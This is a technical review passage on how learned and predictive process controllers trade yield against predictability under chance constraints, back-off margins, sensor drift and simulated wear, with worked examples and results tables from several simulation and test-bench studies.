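Suppose a solvent leaving a distillation column may contain at most 1.0% water. Removing more water takes extra steam that the customer doesn't pay for, so the most profitable permitted water content is exactly 1.0%. Many processes are like this. Output or savings keep growing in one direction until they meet a limit on purity, temperature or pressure. A controller rewarded for yield moves the process in that direction and spends the safety margin on the way, unless its constraints protect the margin. (Some processes are most profitable well inside their limits, for example because a hotter reactor makes more by-product. A margin costs them almost nothing.)

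In *Iterative Model-Learning Scheme via Gaussian Processes for Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, Tan, Mitsos and Cramer (2026) show this for a simulated reactor that makes a polymer in two-hour batches. The temperature has to stay within 2 °C of 90 °C. They first calculated the best possible batch with a perfect model and no noise. When the goal was to hold 90 °C, the temperature stayed in the middle of the band. When the goal was to make as much polymer as possible, it ran along the upper limit for most of the batch.

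A real process scatters, so if the average water content is 1.0%, about half of the solvent contains too much. The plant has to aim lower and keep a back-off, b, between its average and the limit. For a small back-off the cost is roughly

lost profit ≈ λ · b

where λ is the profit gained per unit of movement towards the limit.

### How much back-off a limit requires

A chance constraint requires a limit to hold with at least a stated probability. For a quantity x with an upper limit x_max and a permitted violation rate α, it reads

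P(x ≤ x_max) ≥ 1 − α

If x is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, this is the same as

μ ≤ x_max − z · σ

and z·σ is the back-off. The factor z is 1.64 for a permitted rate of 5%, 2.33 for 1% and 3.09 for 0.1%. Violations ten times rarer therefore cost only a third more back-off, provided the normal curve describes the rare large deviations correctly. If nothing is known except the mean and the standard deviation, a guaranteed rate of 1% takes a back-off of almost ten standard deviations.

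If batches go through twelve steps, each with an independent 1% chance of breaking a limit, 11% of batches break a limit at least once. A joint chance constraint accounts for this by setting one permitted violation rate for the whole batch and all its limits together.

Designers often take the simpler approach of penalizing limit violations in the reward or cost function. This can work well, but *GP--RL--MPC* (2026) points out that penalties on nominal predictions, which leave out disturbances, do not guarantee that the disturbed plant stays within its limits.

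Checking a low violation rate takes many runs. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) tests a trained policy on fresh simulated runs and accepts it only if the upper confidence bound on its violation probability is within the permitted rate. Otherwise, the result is "unresolved". When none of n runs breaks a limit, the 95% upper bound is about 3/n, so a permitted rate of 1% takes about 300 runs without a violation, and 0.1% takes about 3,000. A simulator can produce 3,000 runs quickly, but a plant that makes one batch a day would need about eight years, and the process is unlikely to stay the same for that long.

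### What an unseen drift does to a thin margin

Suppose the water content scatters with a standard deviation of 1 unit (a unit might be 0.01 percentage points) and the plant permits a violation rate of 1%. The back-off, the distance between the target and the limit, is then 2.33 units. If the water analyser drifts and reads 1 unit low, the controller keeps the displayed value on target, so the true average moves 1 unit closer to the limit. The margin shrinks to 1.33 units, and about 9% of the solvent contains too much water.

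Next, suppose the company had installed a better controller that halved the spread before the drift began. A violation rate of 1% now needs a back-off of only 1.16, so the company moves the average closer to the limit and saves steam. Without drift, violations are as rare as with the old controller. But the same drift of 1 unit leaves a margin of 0.16, a third of the new standard deviation, and about 37% of the solvent fails.

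| Controller | Back-off | Violations without drift | Violations after a drift of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old, spread 1 | 2.33 | 1% | 9% |
| New, spread 0.5, whole improvement turned into yield | 1.16 | 1% | 37% |
| New, half of the improvement turned into yield | 1.74 | 0.02% | 7% |
| New, back-off unchanged | 2.33 | less than 0.001% | 0.4% |

The harm comes from using the whole improvement to save steam. If the company uses half, it still saves some steam and has fewer violations than with the old controller, with or without the drift.

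A more deliberate approach is to include the drift in the calculation. If D is the largest drift expected between two calibrations, the back-off should be

b = D + z · σ

With D = 1 this gives 3.33 for the old controller and 2.16 for the new one, and each then keeps to 1% even after the drift. The new controller still saves 1.16 units. The old back-off of 2.33 included no allowance for drift, but it was wide enough to give some protection by accident. An optimiser that recalculates the margin from the scatter alone removes that protection.

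Thermometer noise in the simulation by Tan and colleagues had a standard deviation of 0.1 °C. If that were the only uncertainty, a 95% chance constraint would need a back-off of 0.16 °C. The type K thermocouples that Chen and colleagues kept at 350 °C for a month drifted by 0.2 to 0.4 °C. This reactor runs much cooler, so the comparison is rough, but it shows that a drift too small to notice can exceed a back-off calculated from noise.

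### What back-off cost in simulated batches

In *Constrained Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Process Optimization*, Pan, Petsagkourakis and colleagues (2020) measured how much performance a learned controller loses to back-off. Their method extends Q-learning, in which a network estimates the total future reward of each action in a given state. For each limit, they added a network trained to predict the worst violation in the rest of the batch. The controller picks the action with the highest estimated reward among those whose predicted worst violation, plus a back-off, is acceptable. After training, they adjusted the back-offs on simulated batches (1,000 in the first case) until the violation rate matched the target.

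The first of their two simulated processes grows a cyanobacterium for 240 hours to make phycocyanin, a blue food colouring, with limits on the nitrate concentration and on the ratio of product to biomass. The second is a four-hour chemical reaction with limits on temperature and volume. A batch counts as a violation if it breaks any limit at any time, and the target violation rates were 1% and 10%.

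| Controller | Phycocyanin: final concentration | Phycocyanin: batches in violation | Reactor: amount of product | Reactor: batches in violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy with back-off | 0.166 | 1% | 532 | 9% |
| Learned policy without back-off | 0.169 | 82% | 680 | 44% |
| Model predictive control | 0.168 | 53% | 714 | 66% |

Back-off reduced the amount of product by 1.8% in the first process and 22% in the second, although the second had the looser target. These results are too far apart to give a general percentage for the yield lost to predictability. In the formula above, λ·b was small for the pigment and large for the reactor. A plausible reason is that the reactor's limit is on temperature, which strongly affects how fast the product forms.

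The rates also don't measure how far the batches exceeded their limits. For nitrate, the curves with and without back-off look different only in Pan and colleagues' close-up of the region near the limit, yet back-off cuts the violation rate from 77% to zero. Many of the violations were evidently slight. A slight excess may be harmless for nitrate in a tank, but it can make a batch unsaleable if the limit is a product specification.

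The table's comparison with model predictive control shows the value of back-off more than the value of learning. The predictive controller planned with the average values of the uncertain parameters and had no back-off, so it kept to the limits only on average, and a violation rate of around half is to be expected. A predictive controller with back-off would have been a fairer comparison.

A year later, a partly overlapping group studied model mismatch. In *Safe Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control*, Mowbray, Petsagkourakis and colleagues (2021) simulated algae that produce lutein, a yellow pigment. They built the training model from only 32 simulated batches, using Gaussian processes, which give a standard deviation with every prediction. They used this standard deviation to set the back-off and to reduce the reward where predictions were uncertain, which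 kept the policy in regions that the data covered well. They tested the policy on the original equations in 500 batches, with parameters varying by about 5%. The objective was mainly the amount of lutein, minus penalties for leftover nitrate and for changing the controls.

| Controller | Average objective | Spread of the objective | Batches within all limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy with back-off | 15.23 | 0.10 | 100% |
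| Schedule optimised in advance | 16.61 to 16.68 | 0.24 to 0.25 | 5 to 7% |
| Model predictive control | 11.58 | 4.07 | 15% |

The learned policy scored 8 to 9% lower on the objective than the fixed schedule, but it kept every batch within its limits and more than halved the spread. Zero violations in 500 batches is consistent with a true rate of up to 0.6%, so the test can't confirm the intended 0.1%. The predictive controller did worse on every measure. It planned so close to the limits that it often found no permitted course of action after a small disturbance. Mowbray and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks leave out the best existing methods, which also allow for uncertainty.

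They also warn that the policy is likely to perform worse if a batch starts from a state that the training data represents poorly. This warning applies to drift, because the test included only the kind of uncertainty found in the training data, the 5% variation, and nothing in it moved slowly in one direction from batch to batch.

The yield lost to caution can shrink as a controller learns about its process. Tan and colleagues used data from one batch under an ordinary controller to start a predictive controller, which then ran ten batches, with its Gaussian-process model refitted after each. They ran this 20 times with a 95% chance constraint and 20 times with the limits applied only to the average prediction. Without the chance constraint, the first batches produced much more polymer but severely broke both the quality and the safety limits. With it, the first batch broke no limit in any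 of the 20 simulations but produced much less. Both versions levelled off by about the seventh batch, with output close to that of a controller with the full model.

When the goal was to hold the temperature in the middle of the band, the chance constraint made no visible difference, because the limits were too far from that target to matter.

The simulated reactor never changed, so each new batch justified more confidence in the model. In a plant whose heat exchanger slowly fouls, data from old batches gradually stop reflecting how the plant behaves now. If a model keeps all the old data and assumes a constant process, its estimated uncertainty, and with it the back-off, can shrink while its predictions become less accurate.

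Maximising safety can also greatly worsen performance on other objectives. *Maximizing Reach-Avoid Probabilities for Linear Stochastic Systems via Control Architectures* (2026) compares two policies for a general mathematical system, not a plant. The policy that maximised the probability of reaching a target region without leaving the safe one scored −3509 on the separate cost objective, much worse than the −1367 scored by a policy that balanced this probability against cost. Setting a permitted violation rate is in effect deciding how much performance to give up for safety.

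### Narrow spread, rare violations and actions an operator can anticipate

So far, predictability has mostly meant that limit violations are rare. A plant may also want little variation between batches, or a controller whose actions an operator can anticipate. A controller often meets one of these goals without meeting the others.

The fixed schedule in the lutein simulation was completely predictable because every action was set before the batch began, but it broke a limit in about 94% of batches.

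The opposite happened in *Trustworthy AI for Process Automation on a Chylla-Haase Polymerization Reactor* (2021), where a learned policy adjusted the temperature set point of an ordinary PID controller. In one example, the policy raised the set point to its maximum of 365 K at the start, dropped it to the minimum of 352 K after 100 seconds, and later began to raise it again. This kept the reactor much closer to the intended temperature than a constant set point did, reducing the control deviation by 37.7%. However, an operator would have seen a set point that rarely matched the intended temperature. In another example, the policy would have needed a set point below the permitted minimum, and the improvement was only 0.3%. Much of the benefit evidently depended on the policy being free to choose unusual set points.

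Under chance constraints, the best policy can be to choose some actions at random. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) notes that stochastic constraints generally require non-deterministic policies. Suppose a cautious setting never breaks a limit, and a bold one makes 10 kg more per batch but breaks a limit in 5% of batches. If the plant permits violations in 1% of batches, the best policy is to use the bold setting in one batch out of five, chosen at random. This gains an average of 2 kg per batch but makes the next setting unpredictable. If the setting can be adjusted continuously, an intermediate value will often do as well, so requiring predictable actions may reduce yield only slightly.

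Fewer violations can also come with a more variable return. Gerold, Brandner and Lucia (2026), in *Enhancing Control in Chemical Processes using Reinforcement from Human Feedback*, started with a neural network that imitated a predictive controller for a simulated penicillin reactor, but not very well. They collected 2,133 judgements about which of two short stretches of operation was better, some from a process expert and some from rules derived from the expert's choices. They then trained the network further on a reward that combined these preferences with the usual objective. From 100 starting conditions, the best resulting policy raised the average return from 96 to 110 and cut the number of violations from 3 to 0, but the standard deviation of the return rose from 16 to 22.

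That increase is not necessarily a defect, because the spread is measured across different starting conditions and a better controller may get more out of a good start. The original predictive controller, which the network imitated, had the highest return (116) and also had a spread of 22. A customer who needs equal batches would still notice the larger spread.

### Recipes as a compromise

Operators of batch plants usually follow a recipe, a sequence of steps such as "increase the feed at this rate until the tank holds this much". In *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control*, Brandner and Lucia (2025) kept the recipe and let a network choose the numbers in it, using the same published reactor model as Tan and colleagues. The recipe had three phases and 14 numbers, including feed rates, temperature set points and PID controller constants.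 The network chose each number when the recipe needed it, based on the current state of the reactor, so an operator could read in advance what the plant would do throughout the next phase.

They trained networks for three goals (more product, shorter batches, or both) and tested the best network for each goal from 50 starting conditions. A batch ended when 99% of the raw material had reacted.

| Controller | Batch time | States in violation of a limit |
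|---|---|---|
| Manual recipe with fixed numbers | baseline | 0% |
| Recipe with learned numbers, all three goals | more than 1 hour shorter | 0% |
| Network acting directly on the plant | longer than baseline | 1.54% |
| Predictive control with an exact model | shortest | 0.03% |

The learned recipes were faster than the manual one with no measured increase in violations, and easier to predict than either of the controllers that could change the inputs at every step. The result for direct control partly reflects how hard such networks are to train. Of 288 networks trained for direct control, only 58 finished all 50 batches, and only two of those broke limits in fewer than 5% of states. A better training method might have closed much of the gap. The manual recipe was also conservative, which left room for improvement. The test varied only the starting conditions, so it is unknown how much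 of the saved hour would remain with a fouled heat exchanger.

*Recipe‐Free Synthesis of Optimal Operation Trajectories for Batch Processes* objects that a recipe excludes any operation outside its structure, and optimises a batch reactor and a distillation column without one. Elmaz gives an example in which the task was to replace one solvent with another. This normally takes an evaporation phase followed by a distillation at constant volume. A network trained on a simulation of the process merged the two phases and cut the cost by 24.9%, and a test on a pilot plant at Johnson & Johnson confirmed the results. No operator would have anticipated the merged phase the first time, but once engineers understand it, they can write it into a new recipe so that operators know to expect it. A controller that runs every batch differently is harder to accommodate.

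### Whether better control removes the trade-off

Plants arguably don't have to choose between yield and predictability. A better controller narrows the spread, which makes violations rarer and lets the plant run closer to the limit, so both improve.

Some of the simulations support this. The lutein policy beat the predictive controller on the objective, the spread and the violations, and its actions varied far less from batch to batch. *PC-Gym* (Bloor, Torraca and colleagues, 2024) compared three common reinforcement learning algorithms on four simulated processes: a stirred reactor, an extraction column, a crystalliser and a set of four connected tanks. In all four, the algorithm with the best typical score also had the smallest variation between runs. However, these tests rewarded staying close to a set point, so scatter directly lowered the score. A reward for yield would not penalise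 scatter in this way.

The penicillin study is a better test in this respect, because its return mostly measured product. Two of the networks that Gerold and colleagues trained with the same reward had almost equal average returns, 106.8 and 106.5, but spreads of 22.3 and 18.8. Choosing the steadier one would reduce the spread by 16% and the average return by only 0.3%. A plant that trains several controllers and compares only their average returns could miss this option.

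The worked example shows how far the argument goes once drift enters. The new controller has half the spread of the old one. For a drift of size D, it can move closer to the limit by

1.16 − D/2

without breaking the limit more often after the drift than the old controller would have. If D is 0, the plant can turn the whole 1.16 units into yield. If D is 1, it can use 0.66 units, a little over half. At a drift of 2.33 nothing is left to spend. So there is a real gain on both sides, but it gets smaller as the possible drift grows, and a plant has to know roughly how large that drift may be before it can tell how much is safe to take.

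This calculation assumes that the drift moves the product equally far under both controllers. This holds for a drifting sensor in a loop with integral action. But better feedback reduces the effect of many process changes, and in those cases more of the improvement can go toward yield.

Performance under familiar disturbances can also be a poor guide to performance under unfamiliar ones. Bloor and colleagues trained two controllers for the stirred reactor on jumps in feed temperature from 350 K to values between 330 and 370 K. Within that range, the more aggressive controller fell short of the ideal by 77 on their scale and the gentler one by 139. They then tried a jump to 375 K, 5 K outside the range. The aggressive controller overreacted and the reactor temperature spiked, leaving it 525 short of the ideal, compared with 408 for the gentler one. A jump of 25 K is not a micro-variation,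 and this was a single disturbance with one trained controller of each kind. Still, a plant that chose between the two using only results from the training range would have picked the one that did worse at 375 K.

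## Experiments in which wear, sensor error or humidity was imposed

A direct way to learn how wear affects a controller's performance is to freeze its parameters, deliberately weaken a motor and measure what happens. Researchers do most of this in simulators, where they can reduce a motor's strength by exactly 30%, repeat the run a thousand times and then restore the motor. Most of the changes they impose are far larger than a micro-variation. The results show which controllers perform worse and which remedies help, but they can't simply be scaled down, because a change a tenth as large may do no noticeable harm in one control loop and make another oscillate.

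### Training on many versions of one machine

Domain randomisation is a common way to prepare a learned controller for conditions that its designers can't know in advance. At the start of each training episode, the simulator draws a set of physical parameters ξ (masses, friction, play in the gears) from a chosen range and keeps them until the episode ends. Training then looks for the policy π with the highest return averaged over all these versions of the machine:

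J(π) = E_ξ [ E ( r_1 + γ · r_2 + γ² · r_3 + … ) ]

The inner average runs over episodes on one version of the machine, and the outer average runs over the versions. Keeping ξ constant within an episode suits slow wear quite well, because wear hardly changes the machine from one minute to the next.

In the small loop y(t+1) = (a − g·k)·y(t), with a = 0.9, varying g in the simulator protects against instability but increases the offset left by a lasting disturbance d. If g is always exactly 1 in the simulator, the loop is stable for any controller gain k up to 1.9, and at that limit the offset is 0.50·d. If the simulator varies g by 10% either way, gains above 1.73 make some versions of the machine unstable, so the offset at g = 1 is at least 0.55·d. If it varies g by 50%, the highest safe gain is 1.27 and the offset is at least 0.73·d. The 10% range therefore raises the minimum offset by about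 a tenth and the 50% range by almost half, even when the machine is in perfect order.

Randomising parameters during training protects a policy only against the kinds of change that the designer chose to randomise. Because training maximises average performance, the policy can still do badly on a rare combination of parameters within the randomised range.

### Weakened joints in simulated robots

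Random exposure to damage helped robots much less than random exposure combined with information about which joint was weak. Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026), in *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation*, gave every joint a health h between 0 and 1 and let the simulator carry out only that share of each command:

executed action = h · commanded action

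A joint with a health of 0.7 carries out 70% of the command, and one with a health of 0 does not respond. In the tests, each weakened joint had a health of 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 or 0, which normally stayed constant throughout an episode.

The experiment compared three policies. The nominal policy trained only on healthy robots. A second policy trained on robots with randomly weakened joints. The health-conditioned policy trained in the same way as the second, but also received an estimate of each joint's health. A separate network, HealthNet, made this estimate from the last ten observations and actions, which can reveal a mismatch between the policy's commands and the robot's movement. HealthNet learned from the simulator's true health values, but the policy received only the estimates in the tests because the true values would be unknown on a real robot.

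The robots were Walker (a two-legged figure that moves in a plane), Go2 (four-legged), Cassie (two-legged) and Panda (an arm with seven joints). The table gives the average return for the walking robots and the success rate for the arm, over hundreds of combinations of weakened joints and three training runs per policy.

| Task | Nominal policy | Random weakening in training | Random weakening and health estimates |
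|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 633 | 642 | 776 |
| Walker, running backwards | 184 | 239 | 318 |
| Go2, flat ground | 12.4 | 18.2 | 36.1 |
| Go2, rough ground | 18.0 | 20.5 | 27.9 |
| Cassie, flat ground | 14.9 | 16.9 | 52.1 |
| Cassie, rough ground | 16.9 | 20.6 | 38.3 |
| Arm, stacking cubes | 12.2% | 11.1% | 27.4% |
| Arm, opening a cabinet drawer | 59.6% | 64.8% | 72.6% |
| Arm, picking up an object | 40.6% | 42.0% | 46.5% |

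In all the walking and running tasks, random weakening during training raised the return by 1 to 47% over the nominal policy. With the health estimates added, the gain was 22 to 250%. On the cube task, random weakening alone slightly lowered the success rate.

A simple case shows why exposure alone falls short. Suppose a joint has to turn by 10°, and in training it has full strength half the time and half strength the other half. A policy that can't tell which case it faces, and that minimises the average squared error, will command 12°. The healthy joint then turns 2° too far, and the weak one stops 4° short. More training doesn't help, because 12° is already the best single answer. A policy that knows the joint's health commands 10° in one case and 20° in the other, and is right both times. (A walking robot can correct some of the shortfall at the next step, but by then it may be falling.)

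The policy also needs a separate health estimate for each joint. When Zhang and colleagues replaced these estimates with a single number for the whole robot, performance fell to 82.3% of the full method's. Without any health input, it fell to 74.6%. A version that received health estimates but trained without weakened joints reached 70.1%, so the policy also needed random exposure to weakened joints during training.

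The comparison doesn't prove that a controller needs an explicit health estimate. HealthNet received ten steps of history, whereas the policy without it mainly had the present observation. Zhang and colleagues did not include a policy with its own memory, which might have learned to infer the weak joint from the same random training.

The averages mostly describe badly damaged robots. Of Walker's 1,545 test conditions per task, 1,280 weaken three of the six joints, and 280 of the arm's 392 conditions weaken three or four of its seven. When only one of the arm's joints was weakened, the health-conditioned policy beat the nominal one by 12.3 percentage points, but this group includes cases where the joint doesn't move at all. The health-conditioned policy failed to beat the nominal one in 18.2% of all arm conditions. Zhang and colleagues give no separate scores for healthy robots, so it is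 unknown how much worse, if at all, the health-conditioned policy performs on an undamaged machine.

It is also unclear how much of the benefit would remain for a factory robot that has lost 2% of its torque. In the heated tank, a 10% loss of process gain changed the response to a new set point by only about 2%, because feedback compensated for the rest. Many factory robots have similar feedback in a position loop at every joint, which increases the torque until the joint reaches its target angle. The Go2 and Cassie simulations instead scaled down the target position, so a weakened joint never received the full target. This is a harsher fault than mild wear in a joint with good position control.

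### Actuators that respond late

A worn valve or motor may also act late or unevenly. *RobustRLlib* (2026), a software library for testing reinforcement learning under changed conditions, lets a tester delay readings, delay the execution of commands and vary the time between control steps, separately or together.

If a designer has several trained policies that all perform well in the ordinary simulator, it would be useful to know in advance which of them will tolerate a slow actuator. Karlov and Kravatskiy (2026), in *What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation*, tried this with policies for a simulated two-legged walker. They ran each policy with perfect actuators and kept those that finished at least two of three episodes and earned at least 90% of the best average reward. Several rules then each picked one policy. In new trials, the simulator replaced the command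 u_t with

v_t = (1 − α) · u_t + α · v_(t−1) + ε_t

where α sets the lag and ε_t is random noise. With α = 0.5, for example, the actuator covers half of a sudden change in the first step and three quarters by the second.

| Selection rule | Average reward with lag and noise | Completed episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Highest reward with perfect actuators | 4.01 | 80.0% |
| Random choice among the eligible policies | 4.29 | 90.9% |
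| Lowest estimated dimension of the commands | 4.31 | 90.8% |
| Spectral entropy of the commands | 4.48 | 97.5% |
| Smoothest actions | 3.00 | 47.5% |
| Best choice in hindsight | 4.67 | 100% |

Picking the policy with the highest reward was worse than picking at random among the good ones, possibly because the last few per cent of reward in an ideal simulator come from exact timing, which a slow actuator ruins.

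Karlov and Kravatskiy expected policies with regular commands to cope better. Their main measure was the dimension of the command signal, roughly the number of independent quantities needed to describe its rhythm, which is one for a perfectly repeating gait. Choosing policies by this measure barely beat choosing at random. Spectral entropy, which measures how evenly a signal's power is spread across frequencies, did better. However, this was one walking task, and when many rules are tried, one may come out ahead partly by luck.

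The poor result for smooth actions is a reason not to judge a policy by how smoothly it acts. The rule measured how much the commands changed from step to step in normal operation, not the policy's local gains. A policy that scores well on this measure can still react too strongly or too weakly when the actuator lags.

When a simulator is available, imposing the fault is the better test. In this study, the trials with lag and noise took about 45 seconds of computing. A selection rule based on normal operation is more useful when imposing the fault would require damaging a real machine.

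### Moved sensors and altered pressure readings

Small shifts in sensor position spoiled learned policies for controlling a simulated flow. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Fluid Controls*, Akhare, Sun and colleagues (2026) used the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a one-dimensional equation with chaotic solutions that researchers use as a stand-in for turbulence because it takes less computation to simulate. The task was to calm the flow with little energy, using four actuators and eight sensors that each measured the state at one point. The researchers trained the policies on 10,000 recorded runs of a mediocre controller, all with the same sensor positions.

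Akhare and colleagues then moved the sensors at random, with a standard deviation of 1/48 of the length of the domain, or about 2%. They tested ten such layouts from 20 starting conditions each. Returns fell markedly for both an ordinary network and one that received the sensor positions as an extra input, though the ordinary network did worse. The extra input helped little by itself because the positions had never varied in training. When they trained the position-aware network with sensors that moved by up to 1/24 of the length in either direction, it kept most of its performance on the shifted layouts. They found the same pattern with a simulated aircraft wing that had six sensors and three air jets.

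In the experiments with weakened robots and moved sensors, the policy did well when it had varied training and a signal that distinguished the variants. Training the robots with random weakening but no health information helped only a little, and giving the flow controller position information without randomizing the positions in training didn't protect it.

Unlike a drifting sensor, a moved sensor still measures correctly, but in a different place, so its apparent error changes from moment to moment with the flow. The closest equivalent in a plant is a thermometer that a technician puts back a few centimetres from its old position. This would hardly matter in a well-stirred tank, but neighbouring points in a chaotic flow can differ a lot. These policies received only current readings, so they had no history from which to detect the move.

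Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, examined more ordinary readings. Their controller runs three 30 kW compressors that supply a tool factory with compressed air, two with variable speed and one that is either on or off. They trained it in a simulator fitted to about two weeks of factory data. They then fed the trained network made-up states in which the pressure was fixed at 7.9, 8.0, 8.1, 8.2 or 8.3 bar while the forecast demand rose from zero to three times the flow of the largest compressor.

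The network's output changed smoothly with a single compressor, but with three it jumped at certain levels of demand. Bezold and colleagues interpret these jumps as the points where the network brings in another machine, which they consider sensible because plants normally schedule compressors this way. But near a jump, a small change in a reading can have a large effect on the output. Their test pressures were only 0.1 bar apart, a little over 1% of the reading, and a gauge could plausibly drift that far.

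They also calculated the gradient of the network's output with respect to each input, and averaged its size over 800 random states. Pressure had the largest average in all four versions of the controller they tested. A plant can use this result to decide which gauge to calibrate most carefully. But the average can easily miss the jumps, because few random states lie right next to one, so the two kinds of test complement each other.

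Neither test included feedback, because each state was separate and the network's action never changed the next pressure reading. In operation, a gauge that reads high would leave the real pressure too low, much as the drifting thermometer leaves the tank too cold. Bezold and colleagues did not simulate this. In a replay of one day's recorded demand, their controller used about 4% less energy than the installed one, mainly by keeping the average pressure lower. A lower pressure leaves less reserve for a gauge that reads high, so part of the saving may have come from reducing the back-off that used to absorb such errors.

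### The cost of randomisation on the nominal machine

*Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (Yonezawa, Yonezawa and Kajiwara, 2026) measured how randomised policies perform when the machine matches its model and when it doesn't. A car's powertrain carries torque from the motor to the wheels through flexible shafts and gears. The gears have backlash, a gap that one tooth must cross before it pushes the next, and wear widens this gap. When the torque changes suddenly, the teeth separate, cross the gap and collide, which shakes the car.

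They compared a classical controller calculated from a linear model without backlash, a neural policy that worked alone, and a combined controller that added a learned correction to the classical controller's output. During training, the simulator varied two masses, three damping coefficients and the backlash by up to 50% either way. They trained each learned version five times from different random starting points. The table gives the tracking error (the square root of the summed squared errors) ± its standard deviation.

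| Simulated machine | Classical controller | Neural policy alone | Classical with learned correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly as in the linear model | 0.59 | 0.98 ± 0.18 | 0.80 ± 0.15 |
| 100 random machines | 0.65 ± 0.50 | 0.95 ± 0.34 | 0.70 ± 0.31 |
| 256 extreme combinations | 1.67 ± 1.31 | 1.48 ± 0.66 | 1.09 ± 0.41 |

On the machine that matched the model, the neural policy's error was 66% larger than the classical controller's, and the combined controller's was 35% larger. These differences don't isolate how much randomisation increased the error, because the classical design is close to ideal for exactly that machine and Yonezawa and colleagues did not train a network without randomisation for comparison. They think their range of randomisation was too wide, because some vibration remained even with the combined controller.

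For a plant, the random machines are the more realistic case. On these, the combined controller's average error was 8% larger than the classical controller's, but its spread was 37% smaller. This is again the trade-off between yield and predictability, with tracking error instead of lost product. Which controller is preferable depends on how serious a bad result would be. On the extreme machines, however, the combined controller had both the lowest average error and the smallest spread.

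Randomness in training also affected performance. On one extreme machine, five neural policies that differed only in this randomness had an average error of 2.60, with a standard deviation of 1.02. The five combined controllers had an average error of 1.65, with a standard deviation of 0.18. A company that trains a single network may therefore get one whose error is far from the average, and starting from a working classical controller reduced this variation considerably.

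Yonezawa and colleagues also prove that the combined loop stays within a calculable distance of its target. The learned correction can't exceed a fixed size, so it can widen this distance only by a known amount. The proof assumes a fixed upper limit on the mismatch between the model and the machine. They argue that this limit holds within the normal operating region, but it isn't guaranteed in the cases that matter most, when a rise in g makes the small loop unstable. The mismatch then grows along with the deviation, and no fixed limit holds until something else stops the growth, so the proof doesn't rule out this kind of instability.

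### A test bench with wider gaps

Yonezawa and colleagues then ran the controllers on a real test bench without further training. A linear motor drove three connected masses, and an adjustable gap between leaf springs reproduced the backlash. They set the gap to 5 mm, the nominal value, and later to 7.5 mm, the widest in the training range. The bench also differed from the simulator in unintended ways, such as damping that had changed with age.

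| Gap on the bench | No control | Classical controller | Neural policy alone | Classical with learned correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 mm | 0.739 | 0.263 | 0.400 | 0.234 |
| 7.5 mm | 1.119 | 0.369 | 0.546 | 0.361 |

The combined controller had the smallest error in both runs, 11% below the classical controller's at 5 mm and 2% below it at 7.5 mm. Its error rose from 0.234 to 0.361, but the wider gap alone does not explain the rise, because the two runs used different target movements. The error without any control also rose by about half, and the combined controller's error stayed at about 32% of it. Repeating the same movement with both gaps would separate the effect of the gap from that of the movement.

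Recordings of the two parts of the command show how the learned correction softened the collision. Just after a sudden change in torque, the gap opened briefly. The classical controller, which has no model of the gap, kept pushing hard, but the correction pushed the other way and slowed the motor before the gap closed.

The neural policy alone was about 50% worse than the classical controller on the bench, despite training on gaps of every size up to 7.5 mm. It overshot and settled away from its target. Yonezawa and colleagues suspect motor friction and nonlinear spring behaviour, neither of which was among the randomised parameters. The weakness of domain randomisation in practice is that the designer has to think of a change before the simulator can include it.

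The offset persisted even though the policy's inputs included the integral of the error. A network given this integral does not necessarily use it as a PID controller does. The combined controller, which got its integral action from the classical part, had no lasting offset.

### Optical alignment with imprecise actuators

Backlash caused a different problem in an optics laboratory. In *Automating Experimental Optics with Sample Efficient Machine Learning Methods*, Saha, Charoensombutamon and colleagues (2025) used neural networks to steer a laser beam into an optical resonator, a ring of mirrors that traps light. Six small motors moved two lenses and tilted two mirrors. They scored each alignment by the share of the transmitted light in the desired pattern, and the best alignment by hand reached 0.96.

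The drift in this experiment came from backlash that accumulated as the motors moved, not from anything the experimenters imposed. As a result, the same command no longer led to the same physical position. The room's temperature also shifted the signal, but software corrected this before the networks received the data. The results therefore concern backlash and provide little evidence about tolerance to temperature.

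One method learned a map from motor positions to the score and searched it for the best positions. In some runs it matched the best manual result within ten minutes. But the alignment often got worse towards the end of a run, which Saha and colleagues attribute partly to drift. When the method went back to positions that had worked before, they no longer gave the same alignment.

Their other method uses the spectrum of the transmitted light to choose a correction relative to the motors' current positions. They trained its networks on data from a single run of the map-based method, then repeatedly moved the motors to random positions where almost no useful light came through. The networks were not retrained until about the seventh attempt, and up to then they reached the goal in two steps on average. These early attempts were fairly easy, because the goal started at 70% of the best earlier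 score and rose by 5% after each success. The later results, such as a score of 0.92 within a minute on average, came from networks that kept retraining, so they are not evidence of how frozen networks perform.

The difference between absolute positions and relative corrections carries over to factories. A robot that drives its joints to memorised angles depends on every gear behaving as it did when the robot was programmed. A robot that uses a camera to track the gap between gripper and part, and keeps closing it, can tolerate a good deal of backlash. Relative correction protects against errors in the actuators but not in the camera. If the camera has shifted on its mount, the robot will misplace every part by the same amount.

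### Humidity

An experiment can measure how humidity affects a product without measuring how it affects a neural controller, and vice versa. The moulding trials by Bogedale and colleagues, in which the mould temperature changed as well as the moisture, measured only the product, because no neural controller was choosing the settings. Their results suggest that moisture can affect the product, but they can't show whether a neural controller would compensate for that effect or make it worse.

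Some learned systems take humidity as an input. *IM-Chat* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant for workers at injection moulding machines. A language model answers questions, and when a worker needs machine settings it calls a generative model trained on production data. This model takes the temperature and humidity of the factory and of the machine, with a good part as the target. It generates 64 candidate sets of ten settings: three injection speeds, three pressures, three positions and a hold time. Another model estimates the chance that each set will give a good part, and the worker receives the set with the highest estimate.

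Lee and colleagues report validation experiments that tested whether the recommended settings produced good parts under various conditions. The experiments are a useful check on the recommendations, but they don't show how much a change in humidity alone alters the settings. Neither Lee and colleagues nor Bogedale and colleagues report how a neural controller with fixed parameters responds when only the humidity changes, so the evidence on humidity in this section is only about the product.

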